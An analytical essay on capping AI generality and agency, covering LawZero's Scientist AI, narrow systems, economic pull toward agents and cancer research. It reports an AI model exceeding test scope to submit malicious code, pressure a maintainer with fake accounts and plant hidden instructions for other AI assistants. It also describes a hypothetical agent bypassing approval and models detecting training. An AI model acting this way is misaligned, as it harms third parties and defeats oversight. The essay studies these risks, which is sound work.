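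Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Assuming independence makes a large difference, though, because neural networks learn general rules, so their mistakes tend to occur together. A single mistaken rule, that polite replies are harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1 predictor in 100 had learned that rule, the dangerous fraction would be 1 in 100.

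Bengio's informal account also overstates the guarantee. He told 80,000 Hours that it protects against anything a randomly initialised network would be unable to do except by incredible luck. A typical random network can do nothing, but R_shell also covers the extremely rare ones that happen to predict well, and these would be as capable as a trained network. LawZero needs to show that few of these capable networks are dangerous, but it offers only an informal argument.

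Nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only harmful goals that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, since people can use an honest predictor to cause harm. They also exclude honest errors caused by too little data or computation. For example, if nobody has recorded a drug interaction, the posterior may be wrong, and a predictor that matches it perfectly will still count as safe. The bound also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor or groups of predictors that interact.

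The argument also assumes that the guardrail would work well enough if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. But many answers can each pass the check and still add up to a serious risk. If every answer raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent and the effects compounded, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest spreading a fixed risk budget across a system's answers, but leave the details to future work.

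### Objections and LawZero's replies

Training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a network that pursues a goal of its own, even though nobody rewarded it for having one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledged in 2025 that agentic behaviour could arise in several subtle ways. LawZero replies that to cause serious harm, such a network would have to understate danger consistently across many questions, which raises its loss, and that few predictors do this in just the right pattern. Bengio compares this to playing Go well by choosing moves at random. If 1 move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, the chance that every move is good is 10^−200.

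Developers have nevertheless trained superhuman Go programs in days by rewarding them for winning. Bengio uses consequence invariance to remove any such reward, but the earlier worry about what a predictor learns from goal-seeking people remains.

The rarity argument is weaker when a single mistake is enough to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) considers a case in which an agent proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. A predictor that was honest about everything except one type of malicious patch would have a very low loss. LawZero limits its argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which would help in cases like this.

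Even without an inner optimizer, a system's answers may not reveal its beliefs. A model might represent in its weights that a bridge is unsafe, yet write what a reassuring engineer would say. Christiano and colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. It is hard to train a network to report its beliefs when nobody has labels for them.

LawZero says the Predictor's unobserved variables are sentences in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly in the syntax for facts. A made-up explanation would also have to agree with the probabilities of many related statements, and training penalises inconsistency. Bengio thinks the system's answers might leave out something it has learned, but that its confident answers will be true with enough data and computation. The guardrail can then refuse when the Predictor is uncertain.

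This only partly solves the problem, as Bengio and colleagues admit, because a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words. When an audience member at his talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of these sentences might drift. "The tablets are safe" might come to mean "most doctors would call the tablets safe", for example. The two differ only when most doctors are wrong, which is when an independent predictor would be most useful. LawZero proposes testing for drift by comparing the answers the Predictor gives to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements.

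A correct answer might also recommend building an agent, which was Armstrong's objection to tools. If a minister asks for the most likely way to cure cancer within ten years, the honest reply could be to let an autonomous AI system run the research. LawZero does not claim to prevent this. Its Predictor would have no stake in the advice, so it shouldn't exaggerate the agent's chances of success. The guardrail could withhold the answer only if the designers had listed the dangers of such an agent among the harms it checks for and the Predictor foresaw them.

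Finally, the method might arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy when Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours, and he expected hundreds of millions from governments. He thought training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

Bengio replies with a plan that yields something useful at every stage. LawZero would first adapt an existing model into a guardrail for other companies' agents, which would reduce some of the risk and buy time. The adapted model would lack the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch on contextualized data, but Bengio thinks it would probably be fine anyway. However, if the guardrail is much less capable than the agent it checks, the agent could find its blind spots.

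### Turning the predictor into an agent

Bengio now says the Predictor can become a safe agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he should have been clearer about this and had spent too long presenting Scientist AI as a system without agency. The scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those probabilities to choose what to do.

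The part of the system that chooses actions could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio would use one network for both jobs and train it for both together, to keep the system from optimizing hard for actions whose risks the guardrail cannot estimate confidently. The network would also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are. He says similar mathematics can show that the agent is safe, but the July 2026 paper leaves agents to future work, and LawZero calls them a subject of current research.

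An honest Predictor would not guarantee that such an agent is safe. Suppose the scaffold picks the action most likely to succeed, as long as the chance of harm is below 1 per cent. An agent organising a vaccination campaign finds that waiting for an official's approval at each step gives a 60 per cent chance of success and a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while acting without approval gives an 85 per cent chance of success and a 0.8 per cent chance of harm. The agent will act without approval because that is more likely to succeed and stays under the harm limit, even though all four estimates may be honest and nobody trained it to avoid oversight.

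People could add avoiding oversight to the list of harms, but only if they thought of it first. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that withstands optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need one for the Predictor because it does not search for ways around the definition. An agent built on it would search for effective actions, and some of those might satisfy the definition while defeating its purpose.

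The finished agent would have intelligence, ways to act and a goal, which are all the ingredients of agency by LawZero's own account. Its generality would also be unlimited. All that would remain of the cap is a ban on certain training methods and a requirement to state goals openly, in code that people can read and change. This could still be an improvement over goals hidden in the weights, and companies might accept it more readily than a ban on agents. But it is a proposal for aligning agents, so unlike a cap, it would not protect anyone if the alignment failed. Bengio notes that somebody could remove the guardrails or tell the system to look after itself.

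The original non-agentic Predictor remains a cap on agency, provided that developers use it only to answer questions or to veto other systems' actions.

### Experiments so far

The one experimental study that LawZero lists among its research doesn't test Scientist AI. In it, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters while the models processed a sentence. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish *dropout*, which switches off part of the activity and is common in training, from random noise. A model might therefore be able to tell that it was in training, which matters for any safety case that depends on it behaving the same way afterwards.

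Bengio has described two experiments for Scientist AI. LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune a larger existing model using the Scientist AI method, and measure whether deception falls as training continues and whether the model stays as capable.

The second experiment has already run into trouble. Bengio reported that most open models LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests, which would make the original scores misleading. But several of the experiments on mathematics and puzzles showed that training on one subject often damages performance on others. LawZero will have to separate these two explanations before it can show that its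 method does not make models less capable.

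## Whether a cap would leave AI systems too ignorant of human values

Scientist AI would keep a broad model's knowledge of people and remove only its goals. A cap on generality would remove much of that knowledge, which some researchers think alignment depends on.

One argument against a cap is that nobody can spell out everything they want when they give an instruction, so a system needs some knowledge of what people care about to do what they intend. Systems gain that knowledge by learning about people and the world they live in, which a narrow system never does. On this view, narrowing a system makes it harder to align, because it will follow instructions literally and fail to do what people meant.

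### An instruction with a gap in it

In an old illustration by Yudkowsky, someone outside a burning house asks a genie to move their mother away from the centre of the house. The genie throws her out of the building, which satisfies the wish as worded.

A narrow system could harm people while following its instructions because it knows too little about what they need. Suppose the managers of a care home tell a heating program to cut the gas bill by a fifth. The program has learned from years of readings how the boiler, the weather and the bill affect one another, and it finds that the cheapest method is to switch the boiler off between midnight and five. Its data include nothing about the residents, such as an 88-year-old who gets up at three to use the bathroom. A language model given the same instruction would very probably mention the risk to residents like her.

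The managers can add a rule that the temperature must never fall below 20 degrees. The program might then heat only the corridor where the thermometer hangs, and the managers would need another rule. Each rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but with a narrow system, people have to think of every rule themselves.

### What broad models learn about people

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute once expected. He thinks those researchers used to expect trouble both with giving AI systems instructions that capture what people mean and with getting the systems to want to obey them. But GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked, and it could tell good outcomes from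 bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He expected that developers would be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate substitute for human judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

John Wentworth had earlier given a reason, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), why a system trained only to predict might learn human values. He notes that a simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but in a form that nobody could easily locate. Neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Many of them end up with a single neuron, or a simple pattern of activity, that responds to trees, because the idea of a tree captures most of the information that a mass of cells carries about things further away. Wentworth thinks human values are a similar summary of facts about people,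 and that there is about a 70 per cent chance that networks trained to predict will represent them in some simple way.

If a system already has an internal representation of human values, further training on human feedback could succeed by making use of it. Wentworth puts the chance of this at only 10 to 20 per cent. The feedback has to be good enough to single out human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produce it, since a system that learned this could score even better by telling people what they like to hear. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that the representation exists gives 7 to 14 per cent, and Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10 per cent in the short term. By these estimates, getting a system to pursue human values is much harder than teaching it about them.

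Beren Millidge goes further and argues the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He reasons that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should carry over to new situations more reliably than ability does. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know when things have gone wrong long before they can put them right. A judge can also be cautious and treat anything doubtful as bad, while a system that acts must handle uncertainty much more precisely. Since people write about their values constantly, a model that learns about the world in general also learns those values with little extra training.

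Millidge's best evidence comes from *reward models*, the networks that score an AI system's answers during training by predicting how much people would like them. Developers often make one by attaching a small component, sometimes a single layer, to a large language model. Millidge takes the component's small size as a sign that judging is easy. Its size is also good evidence for the objection to caps, because the component uses the internal states of a model that has already learned about the world. The same layer attached to a protein model would have no information about people to use.

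The comparison with proofs is less convincing, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker to tell us whether a new road will have been good for a town in 30 years. Millidge also concedes that an agent trained hard against a reward model may find the model's flaws, and that he doesn't fully understand how developers would instil values in an agent. Byrnes traces part of the dispute between Millidge and Soares to different assumptions about supervision, since Millidge's picture fits systems that people oversee closely and Soares's fits systems that learn and act on their own.

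One of Millidge's points supports the case for narrow systems, because a program can treat the unfamiliar as bad without knowing anything about people. If the program had no record of the care home's boiler being off all night, a rule against untried settings would have blocked the midnight shutdown, but it would also have blocked any harmless saving that nobody had tried.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

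Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part is getting an AI system to prefer what people prefer, and that complicated preferences make this harder because there is more to get right. One critic in the same discussion compared Barnett's proposal to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which also takes very little code but doesn't solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a model could use its knowledge of values at every step.

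Soares illustrates the distinction with animals. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but if somebody made both species far more intelligent, he sees no reason to expect the chimpanzees to be more willing than the squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes. That is why good answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, don't reassure him. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a reply to views like Millidge's, also argues that the main obstacle is not confusion about what supervisors want.

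An incident in 2026 made this philosophical distinction measurable. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that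 the attack did no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in simulation to find out what the model understood. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

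With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and conduct depended partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

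The models' private reasoning suggests how they came to act against what they knew. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was a planted character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to test that.

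So Mythos 5 attacked even though it had the knowledge that, according to the objection, alignment needs. That knowledge may still be necessary, since a model that could not tell a stranger from a piece of test equipment could not treat them differently. But a model can understand human values without acting on them during a long task.

Developers could try to use the better answers by asking a separate copy of the model the direct question before each risky step, which is close to what Barnett had in mind. This works best if the copy does not see the first model's excuses. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have approved Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

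### The case for systems that know nothing about people

To pressure a maintainer with fake accounts, as the attack did, a system needs some idea of how maintainers respond. A narrow program that searched code for security holes could have done damage, but it couldn't have pressured the maintainer.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant make the general case for putting more research effort into safe designs that contain no *human models*, meaning learned models of people's preferences, approval or behaviour. Their main reason is that people have to judge what an AI system produces, and a system that can predict their judgments can win approval without doing the task. They compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of what the student knows.

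Their example is a system that designs a city's transport network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the designs it might produce are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about reviewers, they might also approve 10 per cent of the bad designs by mistake, and half of the approved designs would be good. If the system has learned what reviewers like and gets 90 per cent of its bad designs approved, only 10 per cent of the approved designs are good, the same share as without review.

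Knowledge of people would also improve the designs, because a transport planner needs to know when and why people travel. In this example, though, half of the informed system's designs would have to be good for its approved designs to be as trustworthy as the ignorant system's.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. If people keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the system, they may gradually select a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure within a system that models its judges.

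They also worry about bugs. A programming error could make a system pursue the opposite of its objective. This would be worse if the objective concerned human welfare rather than puzzles, because the system could use its detailed record of what people value to work towards what they most dread. Manipulation is a similar worry, since a system that models people accurately would need only a small change to use that model against them.

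In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a design of this kind, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a system might predict how proteins fold or design new materials far better than people do, but it would have learned too little about people to deceive them well. Hubinger noted that the model might build another model that did reason about the outside world. He also noted that it couldn't help with alignment research, which is about what people want, so it might speed up dangerous technology, including AI itself, without making anyone better at controlling it.

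It is hard to keep information about people out of training data. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even a set of puzzles carries information about whoever designed them. They suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to form models of humans than one trained on text and video. But that would mean giving up the material from which today's AI systems get most of their knowledge.

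They conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. This is awkward for a partial cap. If developers filtered half of what people write about themselves out of a language model's training data, the model might still know enough to flatter a reviewer but not enough to notice the resident who gets up at three.

### Experiments that change what a model knows

Few experiments directly test how ignorance of people affects alignment. The closest are the earlier experiments in which pretraining text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed how the finished assistant behaved. Their results support choosing the text carefully rather than removing people from it, but all of those models still knew a great deal about people.

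The evidence on model size also gives little support to the idea that understanding people by itself protects against misalignment. Larger models generally know more about people, yet in the experiments on emergent misalignment, size either made no clear difference or made the misalignment more consistent. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra point the other way. But these models differ in training as well as in size or ability, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of understanding people.

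A narrow system that can't understand the reason for a limit depends on people to keep the limit in place. A protein model, for example, can't be persuaded to decline a request for a toxin, because it has no concept of a victim, but its developers can leave dangerous proteins out of its training data. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, this filtering was effective and selective in protein models whose weights anyone can download, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training. The idea that filtered knowledge is slow to restore may therefore be too optimistic for these models.

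### Which tasks need an understanding of values

How much a system needs to know about people depends mostly on whether they can define success in advance and check the result without relying on the system's own report.

| Task | What settles whether the result is good | What the system needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | A proof checker | Nothing |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Laboratory measurements | Nothing |
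| Designing a protein to a specification | Laboratory tests, once people have chosen a safe target | Nothing |
| Heating a care home | Limits that the managers write | Little, if the limits are complete |
| Planning a city's transport | How residents live with it for decades | A good deal |
| Handling someone's correspondence | Wishes that the person never fully states | Almost as much as a human assistant |

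The objection is weak for the first three tasks. A theorem prover doesn't need to share mathematicians' goals, because a wrong proof fails the check no matter what produced it. People still have to decide which theorems and proteins are worth pursuing, and a protein that passes every laboratory test may be a poison. But these are questions about how to use the system, and teaching a protein model about human welfare would be a roundabout way to answer them.

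Heating a care home is a borderline case, since safety depends on how well the managers anticipate trouble. They could have a general language model read the heating program's plan and list whom it might harm, while the heating program itself has no information about people. The language model would need no control over anything. It could still miss something, but it would have no part in choosing the plan, and the heating program would have no information about how to persuade it.

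The objection succeeds for the last two tasks. Nobody could write down every limit that a good assistant respects when handling a week of other people's emails, and an assistant that didn't understand the senders would offend or mislead some of them. An AI system needs to understand people well to do this work, so a cap would have to limit what the system can do without limiting what it knows.

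## Why economic and scientific value pull toward general agents

Capping what an AI system may do also limits what people will pay for it. An assistant that may only advise on emails, for example, leaves its owner to send them. The case for a cap depends on limited systems still being very useful and on developers keeping to the limit. Both depend on how much better general agents are than the alternatives, which varies a great deal between fields.

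### How a human check limits speed

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the steps that stay slow come to take up most of the time. If a human check takes a fraction h of the time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

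1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If checking takes half the total time, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if the rest took no time at all, the process would only be twice as fast.

As an AI system improves, a firm gains more by removing the person who approves its work. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's program takes ten minutes to assess a claim and a clerk takes ten more to approve it.

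| Program's time | Clerk's time | Total | Speed-up since the start | Further speed-up if the clerk goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | None | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 2 times | 101 times |

Gwern concludes that a firm may well replace the person with an AI system that is worse in many other respects.

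The insurer could instead hire more clerks. A hundred of them could approve a hundred claims in the same ten minutes. Hiring more people wouldn't help a high-frequency trading firm, because the price will have moved before anyone approves the trade. The argument is therefore strongest where each decision must quickly follow the last and rivals are also fast.

People can also stop adding anything to the result. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

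"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that doubts superintelligence is a useful idea, also argues that a person who must approve every AI action will either do so without real scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. It expects companies to keep control in other ways, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be worth using. Its main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025.

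The essay also predicts that adoption will take decades. It reports that in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures predate today's agents, but they illustrate how a product can be popular long before firms reorganise their work around it.

Market incentives lead a company to prevent only the errors that cost it money. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk £5 per claim to check a program's decisions, and the clerk catches a £1,000 error in one claim out of 100. The check saves the insurer £10 per claim, so the insurer keeps it. If the program improves and makes such an error in only one claim out of 1,000, the check saves £1 per claim and the insurer drops it. Now suppose each remaining error also does £20,000 of harm to other people. The check would then prevent an average of £21 in total losses per claim,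 but the insurer would still drop it because its own saving is only £1.

The Knight essay describes races to the bottom on safety among steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, and argues that such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause others. Losing control of a powerful AI system would be an extreme case of such harm, so a company's own interest in reliability is unlikely to sustain a cap.

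### Whether making choices helps a system learn

Second, Gwern argues that agents will also be better than tools at answering questions, because a system that chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same effort.

Suppose researchers want to find the melting point of an alloy, which is between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If they test random temperatures, they need about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses each temperature can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and halve the range every time. It needs about ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. Gwern cites a mathematical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

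Being able to choose what to try matters even more when success is rare. A record of random movements by a robot arm may not contain a single successful grip, so a system that learns only from that record has no example of one. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Records of expert work have the opposite gap, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and a system trained on their work may never see what those mistakes lead to. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and Gwern notes that it then went from professional level to well beyond any human by playing against itself.

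Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and it leaves out the extra engineering and often much greater computation that Gwern concedes agents require. Gwern also calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

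The essay also defines action broadly enough to include a network's choice of which words in a document to weigh most heavily and how long to work on a hard question. A tool can make both choices without affecting anything outside itself.

Even when an AI system chooses the experiments, a person can still carry them out. In the alloy example, the system could name each temperature and a technician could run the furnace. If each test takes a day and each approval takes ten minutes, the approvals add less than 1 per cent to the time. In software, where a test might take a second, ten-minute approvals would make the work about 600 times slower. A tool therefore keeps most of an agent's advantage in slow laboratory work but loses most of it in programming.

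A computer scientist who replied to the essay online accepted that agents would be useful and that people need not always stay in the loop, but denied that agency is the main source of ability. The scientist argued that it is hard to find a better way of turning computation into intelligence than training a large model to predict fixed data, and compared the pretrained model behind GPT-3.5 to a forklift. By the scientist's account, pretraining had taken 99.9 per cent of the computation, and turning the model into a chatbot took only a light adapter.

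That split fits the chatbots of early 2023 better than the models of late 2026, whose gains in coding and mathematics came in large part from reinforcement learning. If the reply is still broadly right, a predictor like LawZero's could keep most of a general model's intelligence, so a cap on agency would sacrifice less capability. The cap would also be easier to undo, because anyone who had the predictor could add the adapter cheaply.

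### General agents in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test so far, and general agents have done extremely well in it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company had heard rumours that two of the problems had been solved. A week later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time, forming a singularity. The company also published a version of the proof that Lean can check.

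Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to company figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents found the proof after about 88 hours, during which they sent 2.7 million messages (more than eight a second) and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. A person who took one minute to approve each message would have needed 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

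OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the credit is in dispute, partly because two human scientists were already working on the problem.

In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics. The mathematical one was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and holds, roughly, that waves can focus most extremely only for a brief time. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures.

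In November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The statement is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture and means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

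General models can now also do the one job that specialised provers such as AlphaProof do. In the Navier–Stokes project, GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean version in 17 hours.

These results don't prove that the models did well because they were general, since the reports don't compare them with a specialised prover given the same resources. A prover with thousands of copies and millions of dollars of computation might also have done well. But a developer has much less reason to spend that money on a prover. If a general model costs $1 billion to develop and earns money in 100 fields, each field needs to cover only $10 million on average. A prover that cost the same would have to earn the full $1 billion from people who want proofs.

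Mathematics also suits unsupervised agents unusually well, because Lean can check their proofs. A cap could let agents search for proofs in a sealed environment, provided that only proofs Lean accepts leave it. This would preserve much of the benefit, but the developer would still have a general model that could do many other things outside that environment.

### Where specialised systems still have the advantage

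Predicting protein structure is the standard example of specialised AI succeeding. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources favour specialists in that field and others. Animals and plants that adapt to many environments rarely do best in any one of them, and firms that fall below their market's standard disappear. In a neural network, unrelated tasks can compete for the same weights, which worsens performance on each. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that one system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would predict structures as well as a specialist.

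Proponents of specialized models think specialization is compatible with the "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. As computers improve, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still do better if it trains only on proteins.

Medicine has several such tools. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky lists programs that find breast cancer in scans, predict whether a new drug will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. She says start-ups and universities develop them, not the large AI companies. These tools all depend on a large collection of examples with known answers. AlphaFold had the Protein Data Bank, to which scientists around the world had added protein sequences and structures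 for decades. Weather models similarly draw on long records of the atmosphere.

The argument from limited resources is sound when the specialist and the generalist have equal resources, but they rarely do. A specialist that uses computation ten times as efficiently will still fall behind a general model with 100 times as much computation, unless the general model lacks the right data. Specialists should keep their advantage longest where the important data is not text and someone has to collect it deliberately.

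Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system could match a specialist by specialising internally. Some large models already send each query to only part of the network. That supports their view of how to build good AI, but not a cap on generality, because the whole model remains general. A general agent can also use a specialist as a tool, as a chemist uses AlphaFold. The success of narrow systems therefore gives companies little reason to stop building general ones, although it reduces what people would lose if companies had to stop.

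### What a cap would cost cancer patients

Cancer research is the example AI companies use most often to show what people would lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI will help cure cancer and suggested that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could fit 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. Hassabis has said that AI might one day help cure all disease. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so if these hopes are realistic, even a short delay could lead to millions of deaths.

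Javorsky (2026) disputes the claim in *AI vs Cancer*. She works for the Future of Life Institute and opposes the race to superintelligence, so she has reason to look for weaknesses in the claim. Her main objection, as she told the Center for Humane Technology, is that cancer research isn't held back by a shortage of intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now doubles every 73 days, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed roughly flat. There are already more scientists than laboratories can support.

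She accepts that AI can greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where the basic rules are known. Biology has no comparable rules to reason from, so researchers have to measure what happens in patients. The United States has no national collection of cancer genetic data and scans that researchers can readily use. A Fortune (2025) article on a billion-dollar US government investment in AI for cancer also called data the real bottleneck.

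Trials also take time. Researchers can often tell within weeks whether a COVID vaccine works, because symptoms appear seven to ten days after infection, but most cancer trials follow patients for five or six years. More than 90 per cent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, and better ideas don't increase the number of volunteers available to test them. Companies have also abandoned promising antibiotics because doctors would use them sparingly and sales would be too small.

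Amdahl's law applies here too. If developing a drug takes three years of research and seven years of trials, an AI system that did the research instantly would make the whole process only about 1.4 times faster.

But this calculation leaves out the choice of which drugs to test. If better predictions raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to three in ten, researchers could find three times as many treatments with the same number of patients. More intelligence could therefore help a good deal even if no trial became any shorter. Javorsky's own example of toxicity prediction shows that narrow tools can provide some of that help. It is unclear how much more a general reasoner would add, and her argument doesn't settle it.

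She also puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, about 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion. Moving even a small part of that money into cancer data and trials would probably help patients sooner. But a cap wouldn't move it there. Investors are paying for general AI because they expect to sell it, and if they couldn't, many would invest in something other than cancer research.

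In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre concedes that a cap would delay cures and calls the delay "a real cost". He answers that people can wait until somebody knows how to build such systems safely, and that almost everyone will still receive the benefits, though people who die during the delay will not.

A rough calculation shows how much a cap would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify those deaths. Suppose it delayed by five years treatments that would have halved deaths from cancer. About 25 million people who might have lived would die, which is about 0.3 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive now, the cap would be justified if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.3 percentage points. If the treatments would have halved deaths from all causes, which total about 60 million a year, the threshold would be nearly 2 points.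 If narrow tools could deliver most of the progress and the delay in cancer treatment were only a year, it would be about 0.06 points.

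## How a cap could be defined and enforced

The drawbacks of a cap depend on which systems it forbids, and its benefits depend on whether companies and states can get around it. Nobody can reliably measure generality or agency, so the most detailed proposals rely on something inspectors can count, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers call these *floating-point operations*, or FLOP.

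### Aguirre's tiers and liability rules

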